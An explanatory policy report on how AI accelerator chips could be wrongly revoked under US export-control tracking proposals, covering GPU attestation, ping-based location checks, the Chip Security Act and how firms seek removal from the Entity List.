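# Appeal, reinstatement and compensation for wrongly revoked AI accelerators

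## What does it mean to revoke an AI chip, and is anyone doing it yet?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). The United States controls exports of the most capable ones, chiefly to keep them out of China, and smugglers profit by evading the controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for tighter tracking, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Moving a chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow is usually called diversion.

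Revocation would be one of the few ways a government could act on a chip itself once it is abroad. Recent data-centre GPUs carry a cryptographic identity that the maker vouches for, and the maker could stop vouching for a chip found with an unauthorised user. But the finding of diversion could be wrong, and the loss would then fall on a legitimate operator (the company or institution that runs the chips) that bought them properly and kept them where they were supposed to be.

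### How a GPU proves its identity

Nvidia places a private key in each GPU at manufacture, and that key stays inside the chip. It has a matching public key that anyone may see. Nvidia signs a short digital statement, called the device identity certificate, that this public key belongs to a particular genuine GPU.

Checking a GPU this way is called attestation. It begins when a verifier, which may be the customer's own software or a service that Nvidia hosts, sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, puts them in a report with the random number, and signs the report with its private key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. The verifier checks the report's signature against the public key in the GPU's certificate, checks Nvidia's signature on the certificate, and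 then compares the hashes with the values Nvidia publishes for unmodified firmware. Nvidia runs three services to support attestation: one checks reports remotely, one supplies the reference values, and one reports whether a certificate is still valid.

Revocation would happen at that last service. The verifier sends it the certificate's identifier using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which has long been used for websites' certificates. The service replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown", according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*. It signs each reply and sets how long it is valid. In the documentation's example, a reply from 11 September 2024 is valid for 24 hours. If verifiers keep replies until they expire, a revocation, or the correction of a mistaken one, could take up to a day to reach all of them.

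The status service only supplies information, and the verifier decides whether to refuse the chip. The verifiers that act on this information are currently mostly customers using confidential computing, a mode in which hardware shields data and code from whoever owns the machine. Nvidia describes attestation as the gatekeeper for that mode and suggests it for training on personal data or for running models on company secrets. Plenty of AI work is done without it.

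### Revocation, operating licences and off-switches

People who argue about "disabling" smuggled chips often mean different mechanisms, and the differences matter a lot to someone whose chips are disabled by mistake.

Revoking a chip's certificate changes how others treat the chip, but a revoked GPU still computes at full speed for anyone who does not check the certificate. A laboratory training its own model in its own building might not notice for months. A cloud company that rents GPUs to hospitals for confidential computing could lose those customers within a day or so. This makes revocation a somewhat perverse anti-smuggling measure, since a smuggler's customer running chips in secret is more like the laboratory than the cloud company. If enough other services came to depend on a good status, such as driver updates or a listing on a cloud marketplace, revocation would start to resemble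 a shutdown.

Under a renewable operating licence, a chip would hold a signed permission that lasted for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing, and it would slow down or stop when the permission ran out. The licensing authority could disable the chip by not renewing the permission. An operator could therefore lose the use of its chips without any finding against it, because of a lost connection or an unprocessed form. For AI accelerators this is a proposal, and the bill now before Congress does not call for it.

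Some policymakers and commentators have suggested a hardware off-switch, which would let someone stop a chip outright by sending it a command. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The company argued that hackers would find the switch too.

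The means of revocation exist, but the licence and the off-switch are still only proposals. Nobody appears to have revoked a GPU's certificate for diversion so far. Governments and Nvidia have been working on an earlier step, finding out where the chips are.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced in the House in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that leave the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security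 Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) credited the case with giving the bill new urgency. (Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote; The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* has it as 42–0. Either way there was little resistance.)

The Act is only partly a location-tracking mandate, although press accounts tend to describe it as one. Huizenga offered a later version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let Commerce choose among three mechanisms: a periodic audit at the customer's site; a periodic assurance from a reliable company, usually one with US headquarters, that it still controls every chip; or ping-based location verification. Commerce could choose differently for different regions and companies. The text also calls the company's assurance an "attestation", but it is unrelated to cryptographic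 attestation.

Ping-based verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer completes the round trip within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with its private key, which shows that the reply didn't come from another machine nearer the server. The location check therefore relies on the same identity system as attestation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents it as a software extension of what Nvidia's GPUs already do. A slow answer proves very little, because compliant chips can also answer slowly for ordinary reasons.

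People disagree about whether the industry can do this at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's people told him privately they could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

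The bill's best-known clause, on off-switches, provides in the June text that nothing in the section may be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch or geofencing. This is weaker than forbidding the Secretary to require one, and under the same list the Act does not limit any other enforcement power the Secretary has. Two groups backing the bill therefore seem to overstate the clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says the clause ensures that required mechanisms leave the chips' functionality alone. It is also unclear whether revocation would count as hindering functionality. A revoked chip keeps computing, which suggests that its functionality is intact, but it may lose the use of confidential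 computing, which Nvidia sells as a function.

The drafting history suggests a move away from disabling chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, contains a line about studying ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The corresponding list in the June 2026 text omits that line, but still covers any other method of preventing unauthorised use that the Secretary thinks appropriate.

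For an honest operator, the reporting rule probably matters more than the kill-switch clause. Under the July 2025 draft, a licence holder had to report to Commerce on obtaining "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The committee's March 2026 text set a much lower bar. It is quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise but quotes the bill at length. Under that text, a report is due whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, so a long network outage could trigger one without any evidence of diversion. The June text softens this slightly by saying the final rule "may include" the reporting duty, where the March text had "includes". Both versions direct Commerce to allow people a reasonable time to verify or repair the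 mechanism, which is the closest either passage comes to protecting against error.

A report under the bill does not revoke a chip. Breaking the bill's rules counts as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute, so the penalties fall on people and companies. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to lead to more refusals of export licences, and to penalties for a very small number of additional offenders.

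As of early December 2026, the Act is close to passing but is not law. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July that senators would add it to their version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, and reported on 4 December that the combined bill could appear within days. Until the bill appears, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure whether it includes the kill-switch clause, or which version of the reporting rule it contains.

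### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free, dates from 2025 and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia first promoted it to customers for mapping their machines, watching for faults and checking the GPUs' integrity cryptographically. The tool will now also verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

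The tool estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same town. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites.

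It is much less clear what happens to a provider that fails a check. A headline from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes joining the monitoring programme as a condition of official partner status. If so, Nvidia could most easily penalise a provider by withdrawing that status, and perhaps its place in the queue for new chips, while the provider's existing GPUs kept working. As Martin and IANS report it, the announcement does not connect a failed location check to the certificate status service. However, Nvidia runs both systems, and connecting them looks more like a company decision than a research problem.

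In November, the Commerce Department issued rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that Malaysian customers who had passed every background check now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He was still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

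### No route of appeal

Neither the bill nor Nvidia's tools include a published way to contest a mistake. Nvidia's documentation for the status service gives a support email address but no procedure for disputing a "revoked" reply. IANS's account of the Fleet Intelligence requirement mentions neither a penalty nor an appeal. The requirements and enforcement provisions in Huizenga's June text give operators no hearing and no deadline for a decision. They let the Secretary waive requirements, but on grounds of American competitiveness and national security, which would not help a firm with a faulty location reading. The Congressional Budget Office budgeted for ten extra staff at Commerce, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but not to hear disputes.

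Commerce could still include an appeal process in its final rule, since the June text neither requires nor prohibits one. The text also applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers administrative procedure, so an operator's chances of challenging the department would depend heavily on how export-control law already treats such challenges. The operator may not even be the party Commerce is dealing with, because the bill's main duties fall on exporters.

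Suppose Nvidia revoked the certificates of all 1,000 properly licensed GPUs at a Malaysian cloud company because of a bad location reading. The company would first have to find out who made the decision, on what evidence, and where to send evidence of its own. Even if it won the dispute, the GPUs could not return to service until someone restored the old certificates or issued new ones and customers' verifiers accepted them. The company would also have to stay in business in the meantime. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the fleet earns $48,000 a day when fully booked, so a month's dispute could cost over $1.4 million. Whether Nvidia, the US government or nobody would owe the company that money depends on warranties, contracts and the law of state liability, none of which were written with revoked chips in mind.

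## How could a legitimate operator's chips be revoked by mistake?

The Malaysian company in that example had its GPUs revoked because of a wrong location reading. The same could have happened because of an out-of-date record, a second device using a chip's identity, a failed attestation with an innocent cause, or a mistaken tip. These errors differ in what the revoking authority (either a government body or Nvidia, whichever decides on the revocation) would see, and in how easily the operator could prove the mistake.

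These errors lead to a revocation only if somebody acts on them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to checks the United States could start within about a year, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) want each suspicion to be investigated, with enforcement only if the investigation confirms a violation. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, listed investigation as one response to a suspicious reading and "region locking" as another, harsher one. A region-locked chip stops working when nobody can verify its location or, in a milder version, loses some of its bandwidth until the owner explains. Under region locking, a measurement error would affect the operator immediately. If an investigation comes first, the outcome depends largely on whether the investigator has the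 time and evidence to find the mistake. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would do much of this work, as short of money and running on outdated technology.

### Slow signals and silent chips

A ping check can only set a maximum distance between a chip and a landmark (a trusted server at a known place). That maximum is 200 km for each millisecond of one-way travel through fibre, so a slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is near the landmark or far from it.

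Suppose a properly licensed GPU is in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. Over a perfectly straight cable, the signal would take 1.5 milliseconds each way, or 3 for the round trip. The island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is roughly 1,900 km from Singapore, so a round trip well under 19 milliseconds, like this one, shows that the GPU isn't on Hainan or the mainland. Now suppose a cable fault makes the company's network provider send the traffic through Hong Kong. The signal travels about 2,500 km north-east and then 2,600 km back to Singapore, which takes 25.5 milliseconds one way and 51 for the round trip. Although the GPU hasn't moved, the authority now knows only that it is within 5,100 km of Singapore, a circle that includes Beijing.

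Detours on this scale do happen. In an IAPS example, a packet from Moscow to New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic, travelling 11,050 km to reach a place 7,500 km away.

Some designs would be stricter still. A well-equipped smuggler might have a faster link than ordinary fibre, so a cautious authority could assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Nobody can beat that limit. But the GPU in Kuala Lumpur would then have to answer within about 12.7 milliseconds to rule out Hainan, and honest chips would fail more often. From a moderate amount of experimenting with real landmark times, IAPS expected chips fairly close to a landmark to fail the strict test often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". (IAPS calls these false negatives, because the test is for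 being in the right place. For the operator they are false alarms.)

That figure is the closest thing to a published error rate for legitimate chips, but it is a rough remark in a two-year-old paper. It probably overstates the problem for export controls, since an authority that only wants to rule out China can accept a much looser limit than one that wants to confirm a chip is in a particular building. IAPS also suggests timing signals between landmarks to measure the normal delay on each route, which should reduce failures.

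The authority can't excuse every slow reply, because a smuggler can add delay on purpose to hide where a chip is. From outside, a detour through Hong Kong and a deliberate delay may look identical. But although congestion can slow a signal, nothing can make it travel faster than light, so one fast reply to a landmark whose position is undisputed shows that the chip is nearby, however many other replies were slow. The honest operator could therefore ask for tests at quiet hours and from other landmarks, and could get the network provider's records of the rerouting. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece against the Chip Security Act, objected that the burden of reporting false positives would fall on legitimate firms. That seems right for slow signals, since the operator is the one with a reason to press the network provider for evidence.

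A legitimate operator's chips could be revoked because a landmark, one of the measuring stations used to check their location, is registered in the wrong place. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that timed signals to a rented cloud GPU from stations around the world. Of the 169 stations that got a response, one reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location. The paper treats this as a mistake in the station's registered location, and its analysis discarded the reading because the others disagreed. Such an error is easy to catch among 169 readings, but if there were only three landmarks and one was listed in the wrong city, an honest chip could appear to be in the wrong country, and the short round trip would look like strong evidence to the authority. Retesting from independently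 surveyed landmarks would expose the error.

The same test located the GPU only to within a continent. Estimates are much more precise where landmarks are dense. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error under 10 km in such areas, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Honest operators far from the nearest landmark would be most at risk of having their chips revoked by mistake.

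A chip might also not respond at all. IAPS counts chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among those "behaving suspiciously". But Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can't respond until it has been installed and connected to a network. That rules out responses from spare GPUs in a warehouse or a new cluster waiting three months for its power supply. Firewalls can also block responses. The rented GPU in the 2026 test did not answer ordinary pings, so the researchers had to reach it another way. In these cases the operator's best evidence is the hardware, because an inspector can open the box, plug the GPU in and have it identify itself.

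IAPS would also have regulators watch for a sudden change in a chip's usual delay, which might mean that somebody has moved it. IAPS concedes that the delay could also change because a data centre changed its internet connection. The operator could normally show this with change-of-service paperwork from the network provider, especially if the delay shifted by the same amount on the same day for every GPU in the building.

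*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged each way of locating a chip on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only ping-based checks and physical inspections currently meet all four. Video inspections and inventory software, among others, fall short on security. CSET therefore recommends ping checks for routine coverage, with inspectors sent to investigate any leads. Under that plan, a missed or slow reply to a ping would be a reason to inspect the chips, and the risk to a legitimate operator would be that an authority revoked them without inspecting.

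The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. Feldgoise describes the results in terms of cost and diverted chips found. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of how often such a system flags chips that haven't been diverted. At CSET's best-case accuracy of about 20 miles, poor network routes and chips that fail to respond look like bigger dangers to honest operators than imprecise location readings.

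### Records that have fallen behind

A location reading is of little use until it is compared with where the chip should be, and the official records of that are poor. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which list past shipments to a customer rather than its current inventory. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres in a pre-approved category, Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year. An inspector working from a shipping list could find listed GPUs missing and unlisted ones present at a company that has done nothing wrong.

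Repairs alone would cause some of these mismatches. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Malaysian company with 1,000 GPUs would replace four or five a year. If nobody updated the register, after three years it would list 13 or 14 GPUs that had left and omit their replacements. A repairer might also refurbish an old GPU and sell it, and it could then respond from another country under the first company's name. The 0.45% figure comes from one site and covers only hardware failures, not upgrades, resales or moves between a company's own data centres.

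Resales are probably the messier problem. A GPU may go from Nvidia to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor, then to a reseller, and finally to the company that runs it. Feldgoise notes that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. A clerk could also forget to file the form for any of them. A complete register would need foreign resellers and governments to report sales, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all of them would.

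CSET's remedy is to make a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even as the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET would also have a BIS-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. An honest operator would then have one place to send a correction, but a mistake in the central register would affect everyone who relied on it.

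A mistyped serial number can lead to the revocation of a GPU whose owner has no connection to the case. Suppose investigators find a smuggled GPU in Shenzhen, and somebody copies its serial number with two digits reversed. The result may be the serial number of a GPU in São Paulo. The company there would find its working GPU revoked for no reason it could discover. The error is easy to prove once both sides look at the original evidence, because a photograph of the seized GPU would show a different number, but without access to the file the company might never guess what happened. A similar error can occur when somebody matches the hardware's serial number to the identifier of its certificate.

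An operator's defence against most record errors is paperwork, such as invoices, repair tickets, courier receipts and the manufacturer's acknowledgement of a returned part. Investigators have some reason to distrust paperwork. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers staged non-working replica servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to look for tampered labels and check that the equipment runs. If a technician relabels a legitimate server after a repair, it might now attract suspicion that it would have escaped two years ago. Cryptographic proof is better. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, then confirming a chip's identity by having it attest to that identity while powered on.

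They also propose that BIS pick chips at random and give the operator perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A late arrival would trigger further investigation or an on-site audit. Some chips would presumably be late because of public holidays or lost parcels, and the courier's tracking records should show which.

### Two devices with one identity

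Cryptographic proof can also fail, because a diverted device may present a legitimate chip's identity. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary could extract the keys that ping-based checks rely on. There is no public record of how often this happens to AI accelerators, if it has happened at all.

The legitimate operator's chip would appear to the authority to have moved to China. If that chip was still responding from Malaysia, the authority would see the same identity in two places. Revoking the certificate would then cut off both devices, because a verifier cannot accept one and refuse the other when they hold the same key.

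The operator's strongest evidence would be proof that at least two devices were using the same identity at the same time. If an inspector sees the GPU powered on in Malaysia while another device responds with the same identity elsewhere, the reading from China no longer shows that the Malaysian company shipped anything. Somebody at the company could still have helped make the copy, so this might not end the investigation.

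Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by small physical peculiarities of its hardware, which they call a fingerprint, instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. A fingerprint could settle a dispute only if someone had recorded it beforehand and it still matched after years of ageing and repair. Repairs have already caused problems for Nvidia's existing checks.

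### The Hopper memory repairs

The best-documented false alarm involving AI accelerators comes from a repair that Nvidia introduced for its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Channels in these GPUs' HBM3, the fast memory packaged beside the processor, sometimes go bad. To avoid unnecessary returns, the repair permanently switches off the faulty channels by setting fuses, which are one-time switches inside the chip. It runs during the diagnostics that come before a customer sends a GPU back, and the GPU works normally afterwards.

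The repair also changed some of the physical measurements that attestation checks. Drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation with a measurement mismatch error, which is also the sign of tampering that attestation is meant to catch. Nvidia's advisory states that failures resulting from the repair are not a security vulnerability and tells customers to upgrade the driver. It tells customers who hit the problem before upgrading to cite the advisory to their security teams as confirmation that a known hardware change, not a breach, caused the failure. The advisory's title covers drivers up to r550.90.12, but its list of affected versions also includes 550.113, so an administrator who read only the title could wrongly conclude that a machine running 550.113 was unaffected.

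No authority revoked a certificate over this, as far as anyone has reported. The GPUs' certificates stayed valid, and only the measurements failed to match. But an authority that treated failed attestations as evidence of tampering would have seen many from innocent customers who had a repaired GPU and an old driver. Nvidia has not said how many GPUs it repaired this way or how many failed, so the error rate is unknown here too.

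Once the cause is known, the operator can easily expose the error by installing the newer driver and attesting again. A GPU with repaired memory should then pass, while one with altered firmware should still fail. Nvidia's repair records could confirm the result. The error is harder to show before anyone has found the cause, because the operator has a mismatch and a denial but no document to support its case. The choice of revoking authority would matter a good deal, since Nvidia could check its own repair records, while the Commerce Department would have to think to ask Nvidia for them.

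### Tips and whole-fleet revocation

BIS also relies on industry tips, according to Feldgoise, along with intelligence, trade and licensing data, companies' own disclosures and overseas inspections. Congress may soon encourage many more tips through the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fine the government collects because of their information. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill-tracking page, then shows it waiting for the House to take it up. A House committee had already approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Neither bill appears to have reached a House vote since. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that three chip measures were heading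 into the annual defence bill, but the whistleblower scheme does not seem to be among them.

The bill that the Senate passed (Congressional Record, 2026) has several protections against bad tips. Informants receive an award only if their information leads to a fine, so a baseless accusation should earn nothing. Anyone who wants an award must submit the information under penalty of perjury. The Secretary of Commerce may ban anyone who has sent in multiple reports that lacked credibility, and the bill's protection against retaliation does not cover people who knowingly report falsehoods.

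These rules mostly deter liars. They do much less to prevent honest mistakes, such as a report from a warehouse worker who sees forty GPUs leave at night and doesn't know they are going back for repair. A competitor or sacked employee who doesn't want the money could also make a false accusation at little risk, because the bill permits anonymous reports and the perjury condition applies only to awards.

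Under the bill, the Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation, which must end within "a reasonable amount of time". The whistleblower would get updates at least every 90 days, though the press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), gives the interval as 30 days. The accused company would get no notice under the bill, and the Secretary would have to withhold anything that could identify the whistleblower until a public proceeding required its disclosure. The bill does not provide for revoking chips. If an authority did revoke them as soon as it found a tip credible, the company could lose its fleet before anyone had tested the accusation, and would have to rebut it without knowing the details. Its best hope would be an immediate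 inspection. Counting and attesting 1,000 GPUs should take days, and finding them all would be strong evidence against a tip that half were gone.

Sometimes the tip is right about only part of the fleet. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 GPUs really did go to China. The authority might revoke all 1,000, which could happen if it monitors chips in groups. According to IAPS's paper, regulators will probably prefer monitoring groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company, to monitoring chips one at a time. Revoking the whole group is defensible, because a company that let 50 GPUs go may be about to lose more, and the authority may not yet know which 50 they were. Still, 950 of the revoked chips would not have been diverted.

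Whether the company deserves sympathy depends on how the 50 chips left. Its managers may have sold them, or a reseller may have stolen them before delivery and falsified the receipts. Either way, the company can prove where each of the other 950 is by having it respond to a nearby landmark or attest in front of an inspector. That would not prove that the chips will stay there. Predicting that requires a judgement about the company, which export-control officials already make when they put firms on restricted lists.

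## How does a company get off a US export-control list?

The Commerce Department made such a judgement in late November 2026, when it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide specified American goods to the foreign parties on this public list. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not accuse any of them of actually diverting chips, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted.

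The Entity List is where American officials already decide whether to trust a chip operator, and since 2008 they have had a written procedure for changing those decisions. Listing a company doesn't revoke its chips, and removing it from the list wouldn't restore them, but if Commerce ever has to write an appeal procedure for revoked chips, it will probably start from this one.

### What a listing means

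A foreign company can go on the list, even if it has broken no American law, if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted, is acting, or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The test comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008), which also gave listed companies an explicit right to ask for removal.

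A significant risk is hard to disprove. Even if the Malaysian company from the earlier examples accounted for every GPU, it would still have to defend its owners, customers and compliance staff, perhaps without knowing which of these worried the officials.

The officials may also rely on intelligence that the company never sees. When BIS proposed the 2008 rule, a commenter who had worked on licence reviews inside the government warned that much of the intelligence was poor or outdated, and asked whether BIS would use only reports less than two years old. BIS refused to set an age limit, saying the officials could judge each report's reliability case by case.

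The seven new entries require a licence for everything covered by the US export regulations, with a presumption that Commerce will refuse. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that no American company, including Nvidia, can sell technology to Megaspeed without a licence. Export Compliance Daily (2024) obtained BIS data showing that the bureau had approved a majority of applications to supply listed Chinese companies. That figure overstates the chance of approval, because exporters mostly don't apply when they expect a refusal, and many of the approvals reflected special policies for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

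The Entity List can also name an address instead of a company. BIS does this when several listed companies share the address, or when it doesn't know who is there. The restrictions then cover every company using the address. Its owner or operator has the right to ask for removal. Many companies keep their GPUs in buildings they don't own, so an honest tenant might have to persuade its landlord to make the request.

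### Making the request

The company writes to the chair of the End-User Review Committee. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The letter must be in English and give reasons for removing or changing the entry. The company will usually want to attach evidence and describe what it has done to improve its compliance.

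The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then reviews the request before the committee receives it. BIS warns companies that this review may add to the official timetable, but gives no limit for it. Once the chair circulates the request to the agencies, they have 30 days to vote, unless they unanimously agree to postpone. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the BIS regulation that governs the committee, sets the same deadline for an agency's proposal to add a company.

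An agency that disagrees with the result can escalate the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President, but the company has no right to do so.

The process ends when a deputy assistant secretary at Commerce sends the company a written decision. The regulation requires the letter to state the outcome and that it is final, but not to explain it, although the company had to give reasons for its request. The regulation also doesn't provide for a hearing or access to the evidence. Even if the request is approved, the restrictions apply in full until BIS publishes the removal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. There is no interim relief, even for a company with a strong case.

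The export regulations have a general appeals procedure, part 756, which leads to the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, but it excludes the committee's decisions. The exclusion was still in the text that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations, checked on 6 August 2026. BIS's guidance calls the removal request an "appeal", although the company is asking the committee that listed it to reconsider.

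### One agency can keep a company on the list

The committee adds a company by majority vote but can remove a company or change its entry only by unanimous vote. BIS still presents this regulation, last updated in December 2024, as the current version, and the committee followed it in August 2026 when it removed Atempo, a Turkish company. Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026) describes that vote as unanimous.

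Requiring a unanimous vote rather than three votes out of four could matter a great deal to an innocent company. Suppose four agencies consider its request, and each has an 80% chance of accepting its evidence, independently of the others. All four will accept it with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If three votes were enough, the company would succeed about 82% of the time. The 80% figure is invented. Real agencies also share intelligence and talk to one another, so their votes are surely not independent, which would narrow the gap but not eliminate it.

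Escalation weakens the veto somewhat. Under the regulation, the two more senior bodies can decide without unanimity, so if Defense alone blocked a removal, State could escalate the case and win. But an official at State would have to care enough about the company to start a dispute with Defense, which seems more likely for a big employer in an allied country than for a Malaysian cloud company with 1,000 GPUs.

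The unanimity rule may soon affect companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones, in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A subsidiary covered by this 50% rule could ask the committee to change its owner's entry to exclude it, which takes a unanimous vote. BIS suspended the 50% rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

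### How often it works, and how long it takes

Few companies seem to ask to be removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2026 notice, *Entity List and Unverified List Requests*, estimates 20 respondents across both lists, at 15 hours each. The bureau made the estimate to comply with a law on government paperwork, so it isn't a count of requests received. Fifteen hours looks low, since a company whose chip supply depends on the answer would presumably hire a Washington law firm.

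BIS does not appear to publish how many removal requests succeed, but removals are rare compared with additions. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *BIS Export Controls* (2026), counts 143 additions to the Entity List and one removal in 2025, and no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. The think tank CSIS described this lull in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), before the Megaspeed listings ended it. These counts don't give a success rate, because many listed companies never ask to be removed and many presumably belong on the list.

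The only removal in 2025 followed a committee review and the company's commitments to strengthen its export compliance, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025). BIS concluded that the company did not pose a significant risk, which is different from admitting that the listing was a mistake. A wrongly listed company might do better to promise improvements than to insist on its innocence, but that is an uncomfortable choice if it later hopes to claim compensation.

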